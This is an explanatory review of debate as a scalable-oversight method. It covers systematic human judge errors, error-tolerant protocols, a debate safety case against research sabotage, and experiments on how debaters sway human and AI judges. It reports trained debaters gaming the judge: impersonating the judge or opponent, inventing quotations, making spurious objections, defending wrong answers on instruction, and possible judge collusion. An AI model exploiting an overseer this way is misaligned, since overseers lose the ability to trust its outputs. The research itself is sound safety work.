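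A common remedy for unreliable judgement is repetition. In their work on proofs without an opponent, Chen and colleagues suggest rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer. If 11 people each err independently 20% of the time, their majority is wrong only about 1.2% of the time. If all 11 err on the same questions, the majority is still wrong 20% of the time. Shared errors are a realistic worry because evaluators' biases can lead to systematic errors, as Recchia, Mangat and colleagues point out in *Confirmation Bias*. A judge in feature debate who starts from a wrong prior also errs systematically, because the same evidence always leads that judge to the same mistake.

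### Allowing for a fraction of wrong answers

Prover-estimator debate does not solve this problem. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that future work should aim for protocols that reduce systematic human error, and they cite a proposal by Irving (2025) in the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) post *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*.

Irving starts from a large computation in which people answer small questions. Debate is a way to get its result without running all of it. For the full computation to be safe despite systematic human errors, it has to include other questions that avoid those errors, which is a lot to demand. The proposal therefore explicitly assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from some distribution μ. Designers don't need to know where the errors are, but if they know where some are, they can hopefully deal with those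 separately.

In the protocol, Alice argues that a statement is true and Bob tries to refute it, with one additional rule:

1. Bob chooses a classifier, which marks each possible question as rejected or not rejected.
2. The rejected questions may make up at most a fraction ε of μ.
3. Whenever the debate puts a rejected question to a person, Bob may replace the person's answer with any answer he likes.

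The rule protects against false claims that would win only because people make mistakes. Bob can reject exactly the questions that people get wrong and supply the right answers, so that Alice faces a judge who makes no errors. But Bob can also use the rule dishonestly against a true claim. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, then in equilibrium Alice can win if and only if she has an argument that survives errors on any ε-fraction of questions. Irving is less confident about debaters with limited computing power, because their equilibria could account only for sets of errors that can be described efficiently.

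Suppose that in the earlier debate about 99 research papers, ε is 5% and μ makes the 99 questions about the papers equally likely. Bob can then change four answers. If people say that 66 papers support Alice, she still has 62 after his changes, well above the 50 she needs. But if they say that exactly 50 do, he can defeat her by changing one answer, even if she is right.

Bob's changes add to people's own errors. If people wrongly reject four papers that support Alice and Bob rewrites four more answers, she loses eight. A true claim may therefore need an argument that still holds when a fraction 2ε of the answers differ from the truth. The proposal itself does not include this calculation.

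#### The snapshot version

Bob cannot simply write down his classifier, because a list covering every possible question would be far too long. Irving solves this with a form of cross-examination:

1. The debaters receive the question under debate.
2. The system saves a snapshot of Bob, called Cliff. Anyone can ask Cliff whether to reject a particular question, and the system resets him to the snapshot each time.
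3. The system draws sample questions from μ and asks Cliff about each one, to check that he does not reject too many.
4. Alice and Bob debate as usual, except that Bob sets the answer to any question that Cliff rejects.

The resets keep Cliff consistent, because he can't adjust an answer to suit what he said before or how the debate is going. Alice and Bob both act after the snapshot, so both can account for what Cliff would reject. Step 3 requires no human effort, since only Cliff answers.

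Cliff has the difficult task of working out in advance which questions might matter and where people are likely to go wrong. Irving considers building the classifier gradually as the debate moves from claims to sub-claims but does not know how to do so. Different branches of an argument can lead to the same question, so one cannot simply divide the permitted rejections among the branches.

### Which questions reach the judge

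The fraction ε is defined only relative to a distribution μ. Irving distinguishes between a natural distribution, such as the questions people normally receive, and the induced distribution of questions that trained debaters bring to people. The two can be very different because the debaters choose where to take the argument. They might concentrate on strange questions that are very rare in the natural distribution.

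Suppose people are wrong on 1% of natural questions, and trained debaters steer half of their debates to those questions. People then err on about 50% of the questions that reach them. If Bob's 1% limit applies to the induced distribution, he can correct only a small share of these errors, which is unsafe. If it applies to the natural distribution, he can correct all of them, but he can also rewrite every answer in that region. Alice then cannot win with a true claim that depends on those answers, so debate is useless on these questions. These consequences follow from the rule, although Irving draws only the general conclusion that a low error rate on natural questions does not ensure safety.

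In the causal graph, the debaters' statements influence the choice of question, which influences the person's answer and, through it, the verdict. This path was harmless with a correct oracle because every question led to a true answer. If people make mistakes, a dishonest debater has a control incentive on the choice of question.

Developers can always observe the induced distribution by running the trained debaters, but they may not know the natural one. With either distribution, the claim that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε is still an assumption. Further training changes the induced distribution, so an error rate measured for one pair of debaters may not hold for the next.

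#### Wei Dai's objections

Wei Dai, a researcher who commented on the post, raised two objections. The first was that nobody can verify ε by experiment without an independent source of correct answers to compare with people's answers, and many important questions have no such source.

Irving offered two ways to choose a value for ε. On some questions, a larger team with more expertise and time can give more accurate answers. If μ is known, comparing these with ordinary answers gives some idea of ε. Alternatively, developers could raise ε until the protocol began to hinder useful work, then lower it slightly. Irving conceded that this second option "isn't amazing".

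Neither reply fully answers the objection. A better-resourced team can reveal mistakes caused by haste or inexperience, but not a bias that the experts share. The second method finds the largest error rate at which the protocol is still useful, but people's actual error rate may be higher.

Wei Dai's second objection was that few questions may have arguments that are robust in the required sense. His analogy replaces the person with an imaginary device that can determine whether any given computer program will eventually stop running. Alice and Bob debate whether one particular program stops, and μ gives equal weight to all programs. The answers relevant to this program are a tiny fraction of the total, so Bob can rewrite all of them. Alice then has little hope of winning unless she can prove her answer without the device. Wei Dai also asked whether Bob really chooses his classifier after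 seeing the question. In the snapshot version, Bob does. Irving's reply did not address the analogy.

The papers example has the same weakness. If μ covers a million questions equally, a 5% limit lets Bob change 50,000 answers, including all 99 that matter to Alice. Chen and colleagues' definition of robustness avoids this by applying the limit only to the questions used in the particular computation, so Bob could change just four of the 99. But people would then have to be right on at least 95% of the questions in each computation, not just on average over all questions, and their accuracy might be well below 95% in a computation about an unfamiliar subject.

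Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, argued that the theory needs a much more detailed account of human error. People make more mistakes when they are ill, tired, rushed or under someone's influence. Some of these conditions cause mostly random errors, while manipulation causes errors in a predictable direction. This is a problem for a fixed ε, because a debater who tires or flatters a person may change which questions that person gets wrong. The bound would have to hold in every state of mind the debaters could cause.

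### A person who carries out checks imperfectly

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) imposes a condition of this kind. Its model has a single AI system, called the prover, and a person who questions it. In the main example, the prover claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts. Before the dialogue begins, the organiser lists every requirement the schedule must meet, for example that a speaker's two sessions do not overlap. The organiser then picks requirements at random and checks them against fixed records.

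A false claim can survive a round in two ways, and the model has a bound for each:

- **An uninformative check.** Even if the person carries out the check correctly, it may miss the problem. The probability that a false claim passes is at most q. With one conflict among 100 requirements, q is 0.99.
- **A human mistake.** The person may misread a record or compare the wrong times. The probability of carrying out the check correctly is at least c.

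In the worst case, every human mistake lets the false claim through. The chance that it passes the round is then at most:

1 − c(1 − q)

The person rejects the claim at the first failed check and accepts it once the product of these bounds over all passed checks falls to a chosen limit, δ. Zhang and colleagues prove that the probability of ever accepting a false claim is then at most δ, whatever strategy the prover uses. Their second theorem states that, if there is time for enough checks, the person accepts a true claim with probability at least the product, over all rounds, of c and the chance that the prover gives an adequate reply.

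These guarantees trade off against each other because each further check makes a false claim less likely to survive but gives a true claim another chance to fail. In the schedule example with c = 0.9 and δ = 0.05, the bound for each round is 0.991, and the organiser needs more than 300 passed checks. The probability of making no mistakes in that many checks could be less than one in a trillion, so the second theorem gives almost no assurance that the organiser will accept a good schedule.

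More informative checks work much better. To verify the product of two matrices, a person can repeat the whole multiplication or use a quick random test that exposes a wrong product at least half the time. Zhang and colleagues assume that the person would do the full multiplication correctly with probability 0.938, so a wrong product could get through up to 6.2% of the time, which is above a 5% target. Five quick tests take the same total effort and lower that limit to 3.3%, and the person still accepts a correct product at least 91% of the time. The human reliability figures are assumed, not measured.

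#### Why an average success rate is not enough

Both bounds must hold after every possible dialogue and against every strategy the prover might use, including giving accurate replies arranged to make checking harder. Zhang and colleagues therefore reject average success rates as evidence for c.

Suppose, in an invented example, that people carry out a check correctly 95% of the time on average, but only 60% of the time when the prover presents the records confusingly. A check done correctly exposes a false claim half the time. If we use the average, requiring a claim to pass five checks appears to limit false acceptance to 4%. But a prover who always used the confusing format could get false claims accepted as much as 17% of the time.

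This is one way to represent the missing path through the judge's state. The prover's reply affects the person's concentration, which affects whether they do the check correctly. The lower bound c limits the damage. Debate would need a bound that holds against statements from two debaters, and possibly against their combined effect.

Drawing requirements at random from a list fixed in advance also prevents the prover from choosing which questions reach the person. Follow-up questions that depend on the dialogue let the prover influence that choice again, so Zhang and colleagues propose setting a fixed probability of a random check in each round and calculating the evidence as though the follow-up questions caught nothing. This deals with the query-distribution problem for claims that reduce to a complete list of checkable requirements, but not for open-ended questions about research strategy,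 which have no such list.

Simulations with AI models in both roles show how much a verifier's reliability can vary. Zhang and colleagues told Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 to defend wrong answers to 198 difficult science questions, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 6.1% of them. Haiku accepted 9.1% when they also told Sonnet that the verifier was a smaller model and instructed it to keep its defence convincing, but this difference could be due to chance. In a separate test on a harder set of questions, with no instruction to deceive, Haiku accepted 32% of Sonnet's wrong initial answers unchanged and 25% of its correct ones. No people took part, so these figures cannot supply a value for c.

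### Good human input in the debate safety case

In a safety case, a developer sets out the reasons and evidence for believing that a particular use of a system is safe. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by producing false results. A developer would have to defend four claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to an equilibrium of the debate game.
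2. In such an equilibrium, the agent is rarely wrong.
3. Continued training keeps the error rate low while the agent is in use.
4. The setting can tolerate the errors that remain.

The second claim depends on good human input, meaning that people reward correct answers reliably enough on the questions that reach them. The sketch's other two key assumptions are that the debate protocol avoids obfuscated arguments and that the debaters do not hold back from exploring strategies that would earn them more reward.

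Buhl and colleagues compare debate with an imaginary computation that expands every argument and counterargument and has a judge assess every path. If the judge's errors are systematic enough, debate will give a wrong answer even if it reproduces the computation's result perfectly. They also assume that a model simulates the human judge, which introduces a second source of error. A developer must therefore show that people's systematic error is limited and that the simulation has no large systematic departures from their judgement. The simulated judge might even misrepresent human judgement deliberately, perhaps in collusion with the debaters.

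Trial debates could provide some of the evidence about the judge's systematic error. In mathematics, researchers can compare the judge's verdicts with known answers, but good performance there may not carry over to questions without known answers. On those questions, researchers can look for familiar biases but may miss unfamiliar ones. Nobody knows how low the systematic error has to be. Buhl and colleagues expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the safety case to establish. They restrict the agent to conceptual and empirical questions about AI research, partly because they expect less systematic bias on these than on questions involving value judgements.

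They hope to improve human input with better tools, a better choice of judges, and protocols that let debaters block claims that people are likely to get wrong. In an online version of the sketch, UK AISI lists this last idea as an open problem and refers readers to Irving's proposal.

The assumptions about exploration and human input also depend on each other. Buhl and colleagues note that more exploration does not necessarily help if the reward is bad. In the answer game, debaters who explore thoroughly are more likely to find the judge's blind spot, and once they can predict it well enough, both do best by lying there.

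As an extra safeguard for finished research papers, the sketch has the developer run several debates about each paper and use it only if every debate ends in its favour. Suppose the judge wrongly approves 20% of false papers. If these errors are independent, a false paper passes five debates only about 0.03% of the time. If they come from a fixed blind spot, the judge makes the same mistake in all five debates, and 20% of false papers still pass.

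## Experiments on how debaters' statements move human and AI judges

Researchers can estimate how much presentation affects a verdict by changing how one debater argues while keeping the facts of the case the same. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, from October 2026, reports an experiment of this kind with 369 people. The experiment is relevant to the path in the extended graph from a debater's statements through the judge's state, B, to the verdict.

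### Same facts, different rhetoric

The researchers took four detective stories with known solutions and had AI models debate each one, with one side accusing the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. Each debate had six turns. The first two laid out facts from the story and were the same in every version. Each story had one ordinary debate and 16 in which one side argued in a way designed to exploit a bias. That side used technical-sounding language, reasoned badly, spoke at greater length, or made certain information prominent early on. The other side's turns were the same as in the ordinary debate.

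Each participant read one of the 68 debates and chose the guilty suspect. The first speaker won 67% of the time when its own side used the rhetoric and 50% of the time when the opponent did. The average shift from giving one side the rhetoric is half of that difference, and the researchers' model estimates this shift at 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). The researchers decided which version each person read and gave the rhetoric to the true and false sides equally often, so the shift comes from presentation and not from better speakers having better cases.

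The estimates for the four types of rhetoric ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points. None was statistically significant on its own, since the plan allowed only about 80 readers for each type.

The 8.6 points probably overstate what such rhetoric usually achieves. Before the study, six AI models judged every debate, and the researchers kept a manipulated version only if it moved at least one model towards the manipulated side and none away from it. They rewrote the rest.

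The evidence wasn't completely fixed either. The longer speeches added a supporting reason, and the versions with early prominence moved information, so part of their effect may have passed through the evidence, E. The versions with technical language and bad reasoning kept the original plan of what to argue. Their estimated effects were smaller, at 7.2 and 7.1 points against 11.1 and 9.2 for the other two, but the study was too small to distinguish them.

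The opponent also had no chance to object to the rhetoric, because the researchers reused its turns from the ordinary debate. They never gave the rhetoric to both sides. In terms of the toy debate between Alice and Bob, the experiment measures what one debater gains by misleading while the other carries on as before. This is evidence of an incentive to mislead, but it doesn't show what two trained debaters would end up doing.

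Participants who correctly identified the manipulated side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. Only 30% identified it, and they did so after giving their verdict, so some may have called a side biased because they had already rejected it.

Speaking order also seemed to matter. Participants were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Each story kept the same order throughout, so some of this difference may come from the stories themselves. The result fits the earlier suggestion that a first speaker's framing can anchor the judge. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), an AI judge instead favoured the debater who spoke second and could reply to the other within the same round.

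### Judges who start with the wrong belief

A judge's accuracy after a debate depends partly on what the judge believed before it. Someone who thinks supersonic aircraft never existed, for example, is more likely to accept a false claim about past US policy on them. Carro and colleagues therefore asked about beliefs first in their 2026 study of people and weaker AI judges. They recruited 507 people across five conditions and balanced each so that about half the participants began with a true general belief about their topic and half with a false one.

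Participants chose between two specific claims, then either read a debate or exchanged messages with a single AI adviser that argued for one of them, and then chose again. Each person judged only one case, so nobody could learn from earlier debates.

Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read a debate, and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% among those with a single adviser. The debate group had more room to improve because it started ten points lower. The percentages imply groups of 92 and 80 people, and with groups that small, the final gap of 9 points could easily be due to chance. The study is therefore better evidence that debate corrected people's judgements than that it worked better than a single adviser.

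Combining several people's judgements helped little. A majority vote after the debate was right 62.5% of the time, compared with 61.3% for individual judgements in the same data. Weighting votes by confidence raised the figure to 65.3%.

Debate had mixed effects on AI judges' accuracy. Some judges had instructions to hold a true or false general belief. Debate moved Claude Sonnet 4 further towards its assigned belief, raising its accuracy from 91.4% to 93.4% when the belief was true and lowering it from 13.1% to 8.1% when it was false. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 50.3% to 60.1% overall. Among judges without an assigned belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Gemma-3-4B, a small open-weight model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

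An AI judge that sticks to a false belief may just be obeying its instructions, so these tests don't closely reproduce a person's prior. Even the judges without such instructions responded very differently to the same debates, so an estimate of how statements affect one AI judge's verdict may not apply to another AI judge, let alone to people.

### Debate compared with a single adviser

Michael and colleagues (2023) and Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debate helped judges more than a single adviser did when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, extended the comparison to tasks where the judge could see everything and found more mixed results. Later experiments have measured judges' beliefs before the debate and trained AI systems to win debates about answers they produced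 themselves.

For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The participants judged factual claims about the disease in 448 debates and in 448 sessions with a single adviser, who argued for the right answer about half the time. The table also includes the 2026 result for comparison.

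| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after a single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| All participants, COVID-19 claims | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| Participants in the 2026 study | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |

The final ten-point gap across all the COVID-19 sessions was statistically significant, but the gap among sceptical participants was not. When a single adviser argued for a false answer and the judge had started with the right one, the judge switched about half the time.

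*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) objects to comparisons of this kind because judge accuracy does not always measure what matters for training, which is how much more an AI system gains by arguing for the truth than for a falsehood. Accuracy measures this in a debate where both sides speak at once, but not when the judge hears from a single adviser.

A rough new calculation from the session counts that Rahman and colleagues published suggests that both arrangements favoured the truth on average, and that debate favoured it more. The judge sided with the adviser in about 84% of sessions when the adviser's answer was true and 63% when it was false, a difference of 21 percentage points. A debater won 70% of the time with the true answer and 30% with the false one, a difference of 40 points.

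### Deferring to a system that is usually right

Judges have little reason to trust an adviser that is wrong half the time, but a deployed system would usually be right, and judges who know this may accept its answers. Recchia and colleagues tested this with 192 people, who each answered four hard questions about law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They could consult an AI model that they knew was right most of the time. The model's own answer was right on exactly three of the four questions.

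All participants could question the model freely, but half of them first read its arguments for both possible answers, which amounts to a debate with one turn per side. Afterwards, the two groups together were right 71% of the time, less than the 75% they would have scored by always accepting the model's answer.

The people who read both arguments scored 73% and the others scored 69%, but the planned tests showed no significant benefit. In an unplanned analysis, people who had read both arguments were more accurate on questions where the model was wrong, and in general they moved less towards the model's answer. This could help a supervisor whose main job is to catch rare mistakes. However, the people who read both arguments gave less accurate probabilities overall than the other group.

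In a second experiment, participants checked the AI system's answers by searching online. They became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones. In the published version, Recchia and colleagues caution that their null results apply only to these simple protocols and provide little evidence about the wider prospects for supervising AI.

The 2019 diagram has no arrow for this bias, which would run from the judge's knowledge of the system's preferred answer to the verdict. Opposing arguments seem to weaken its effect. When two equally capable systems argue for different answers, the judge has no single preferred answer to defer to, though the judge might still guess which side the system would normally take.

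### When an AI judge checks the critic's claims

A verdict on whether a single answer is right can still be useful as a reward label for training. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studied debate as a source of these labels. One AI model, the proposer, wrote a solution and argued for it. A critic said whether it agreed and why, and a weaker model then labelled the solution correct or incorrect. The proposer chose its own answer and the critic could agree with it, so neither had to defend a position it rejected. The comparison condition had no critic.

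The score was macro-F1, which averages how well the judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies incorrect ones, so a judge can't score well by approving everything. The last column shows how often the judge did its own checking in a reviewed set of correct verdicts.

| Debater and judge | Task | Change in score with a critic | Judge checked, without → with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
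| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 points | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Abstract puzzles | +14.0 points | 88% → 91% |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Abstract puzzles | +15.7 points | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 points | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points | 67% → 53% |

The three large gains were statistically significant, although the first fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. In these pairs, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's objections as claims to check. Most of the benefit came from the judge rejecting more bad solutions, and wrongful approvals fell by 7.3 to 10 percentage points.

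In the two pairs without a clear gain, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often summarised what the critic had said instead of checking it. One can read this as the critic influencing the judge along the extended graph's path through trust in the speaker. A judge who tests a critic's counterexample is influenced along the other path, through evidence. Elasky and colleagues do not use the graph, and with only five pairs they offer their explanation as a hypothesis. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) added mathematics problems and described the condition as a minimum level of capability for the judge.

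Nearly all the improvement came from the critic's first statement. Further rounds did not measurably change the labels, which suggests that one independent critique may be enough when nobody is training the debaters.

### What assigned sides leave unmeasured

Debaters argued assigned sides in most of the experiments with human judges, so these experiments at best estimate p from the answer game, and only for arguments written by systems that had not trained against that judge. A claim about equilibrium needs evidence about whether debaters choose true answers once they have learned what wins.

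In the 2025 experiments by Carro and colleagues, untrained models tended to pick the side that suited the judge, but they were more persuasive when they defended the position they had favoured beforehand. This somewhat supports the idea that lying is harder, if lying means arguing against one's own belief. However, another AI model, comparing arguments in pairs, rated the ones that went against the debater's belief as higher in quality.

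*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that the judge became more accurate when debaters were trained through self-play to win. The debaters had to defend a wrong answer half the time, so the result concerns the judge's accuracy, not the debaters' choice of answers.

### Training debaters to win

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, from August 2026, bears more directly on the equilibrium question because one debater produces its own answer. Researchers at Google DeepMind trained one Gemini model to play both debaters, Alice and Bob. Alice solves a competition-style mathematics problem, and Bob criticises her solution. A smaller Gemini model, kept fixed during training, reads both and votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is right. Alice's reward is the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's is the rest. The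 researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

They also trained Alice alone with the same judge. She improved at first, then learned to exploit the judge, so her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained passages that impersonated the judge or Bob.

With Bob in the game, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and Alice's accuracy remained near its peak of 74.7%. Her peak was 72.6% when she trained alone and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. The stability matters more in practice than the two-point gain over training alone, because when the answers aren't known, nobody can tell when to stop training.

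Some of the delay in exploiting the judge may reflect slower learning. The researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate, and only half of each training batch improved Alice's solutions.

A wrong answer to a hard mathematics problem is often a mistake rather than a lie, so accuracy mixes skill with honesty. To separate the two better, the researchers instructed Alice to give wrong answers, then trained her on the judge's verdicts as before. At first she gave false answers on purpose, but she learned to ignore the instruction and reached about the same peak accuracy as usual. This also happened without Bob, so even an unaided judge rewarded correct answers often enough to produce the change.

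#### What Bob learned

In most runs, Bob's instructions told him to confirm correct solutions, but his reward was highest when the judge rejected Alice. He often conceded early in training but rarely by the end. He pointed out real gaps in her reasoning and also quibbled over the wording of problems. In preliminary runs without a word limit, his critiques grew much longer and he won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. A limit of 50 to 150 words kept the game balanced but left him less room to explain subtle errors.

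The researchers then weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its answers to fewer than fifty words. Bob often invented quotations from Alice's solution, and the judge believed him. Letting Alice reply made the judge more reliable and raised her accuracy almost to what it had been with the ordinary judge. Her replies also contained a lot of aggressive rhetoric.

In a further test, they froze Alice and used the correct answers to train Bob. He learned to classify her solutions as right or wrong reasonably well, but when he was trained to convince the judge of the correct verdict, he improved only slowly. This supports the earlier concern that a debater may know the truth but be unable to convince the judge of it.

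To see whether training had settled down, the researchers matched each version of Alice with slightly earlier and later versions of Bob. After about 40% of training, neither side seemed to improve consistently, and the two showed no clear sign of cycling through strategies. This is weaker than a Nash equilibrium, since a strategy that neither had tried might still have won. The paper also describes a concurrent experiment on easier problems, in which the solver became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections, making the judge less reliable.

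#### Whether the critic needs training

The research group Arcadia Alignment approximated training using less compute. For each question, it generated 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution, and had a weaker AI model score every combination. Choosing the highest-scoring solutions imitates training the proposer, and choosing the most damaging critiques imitates training the critic.

On a set of programming problems, choosing solutions by the judge's score alone made them more convincing but less accurate. Adding a critic removed this effect. Choosing the strongest critiques instead of ordinary ones made no significant difference on programming, abstract puzzles or formal mathematics. However, the main analysis covered only 28 questions, and the researchers do not rule out a benefit from stronger critics.

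This seems to conflict with the Google DeepMind results, in which preliminary runs with a critic that did not train alongside Alice did no better than runs with no critic. One possible reason is that a fixed critic can sort through existing solutions but cannot stop Alice from learning new ways to win during thousands of training steps.

Choosing the best of many samples also treats each question separately, so it can't reveal a trick that a debater learns on one question and uses on all the others. The Google DeepMind researchers found signs that such tricks transfer easily. When they trained on a fifth of the data, the rewards from an AI judge carried over to new problems better than the rewards for correct answers. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses may be similar across questions, while mathematical skill is more specific to the problem.
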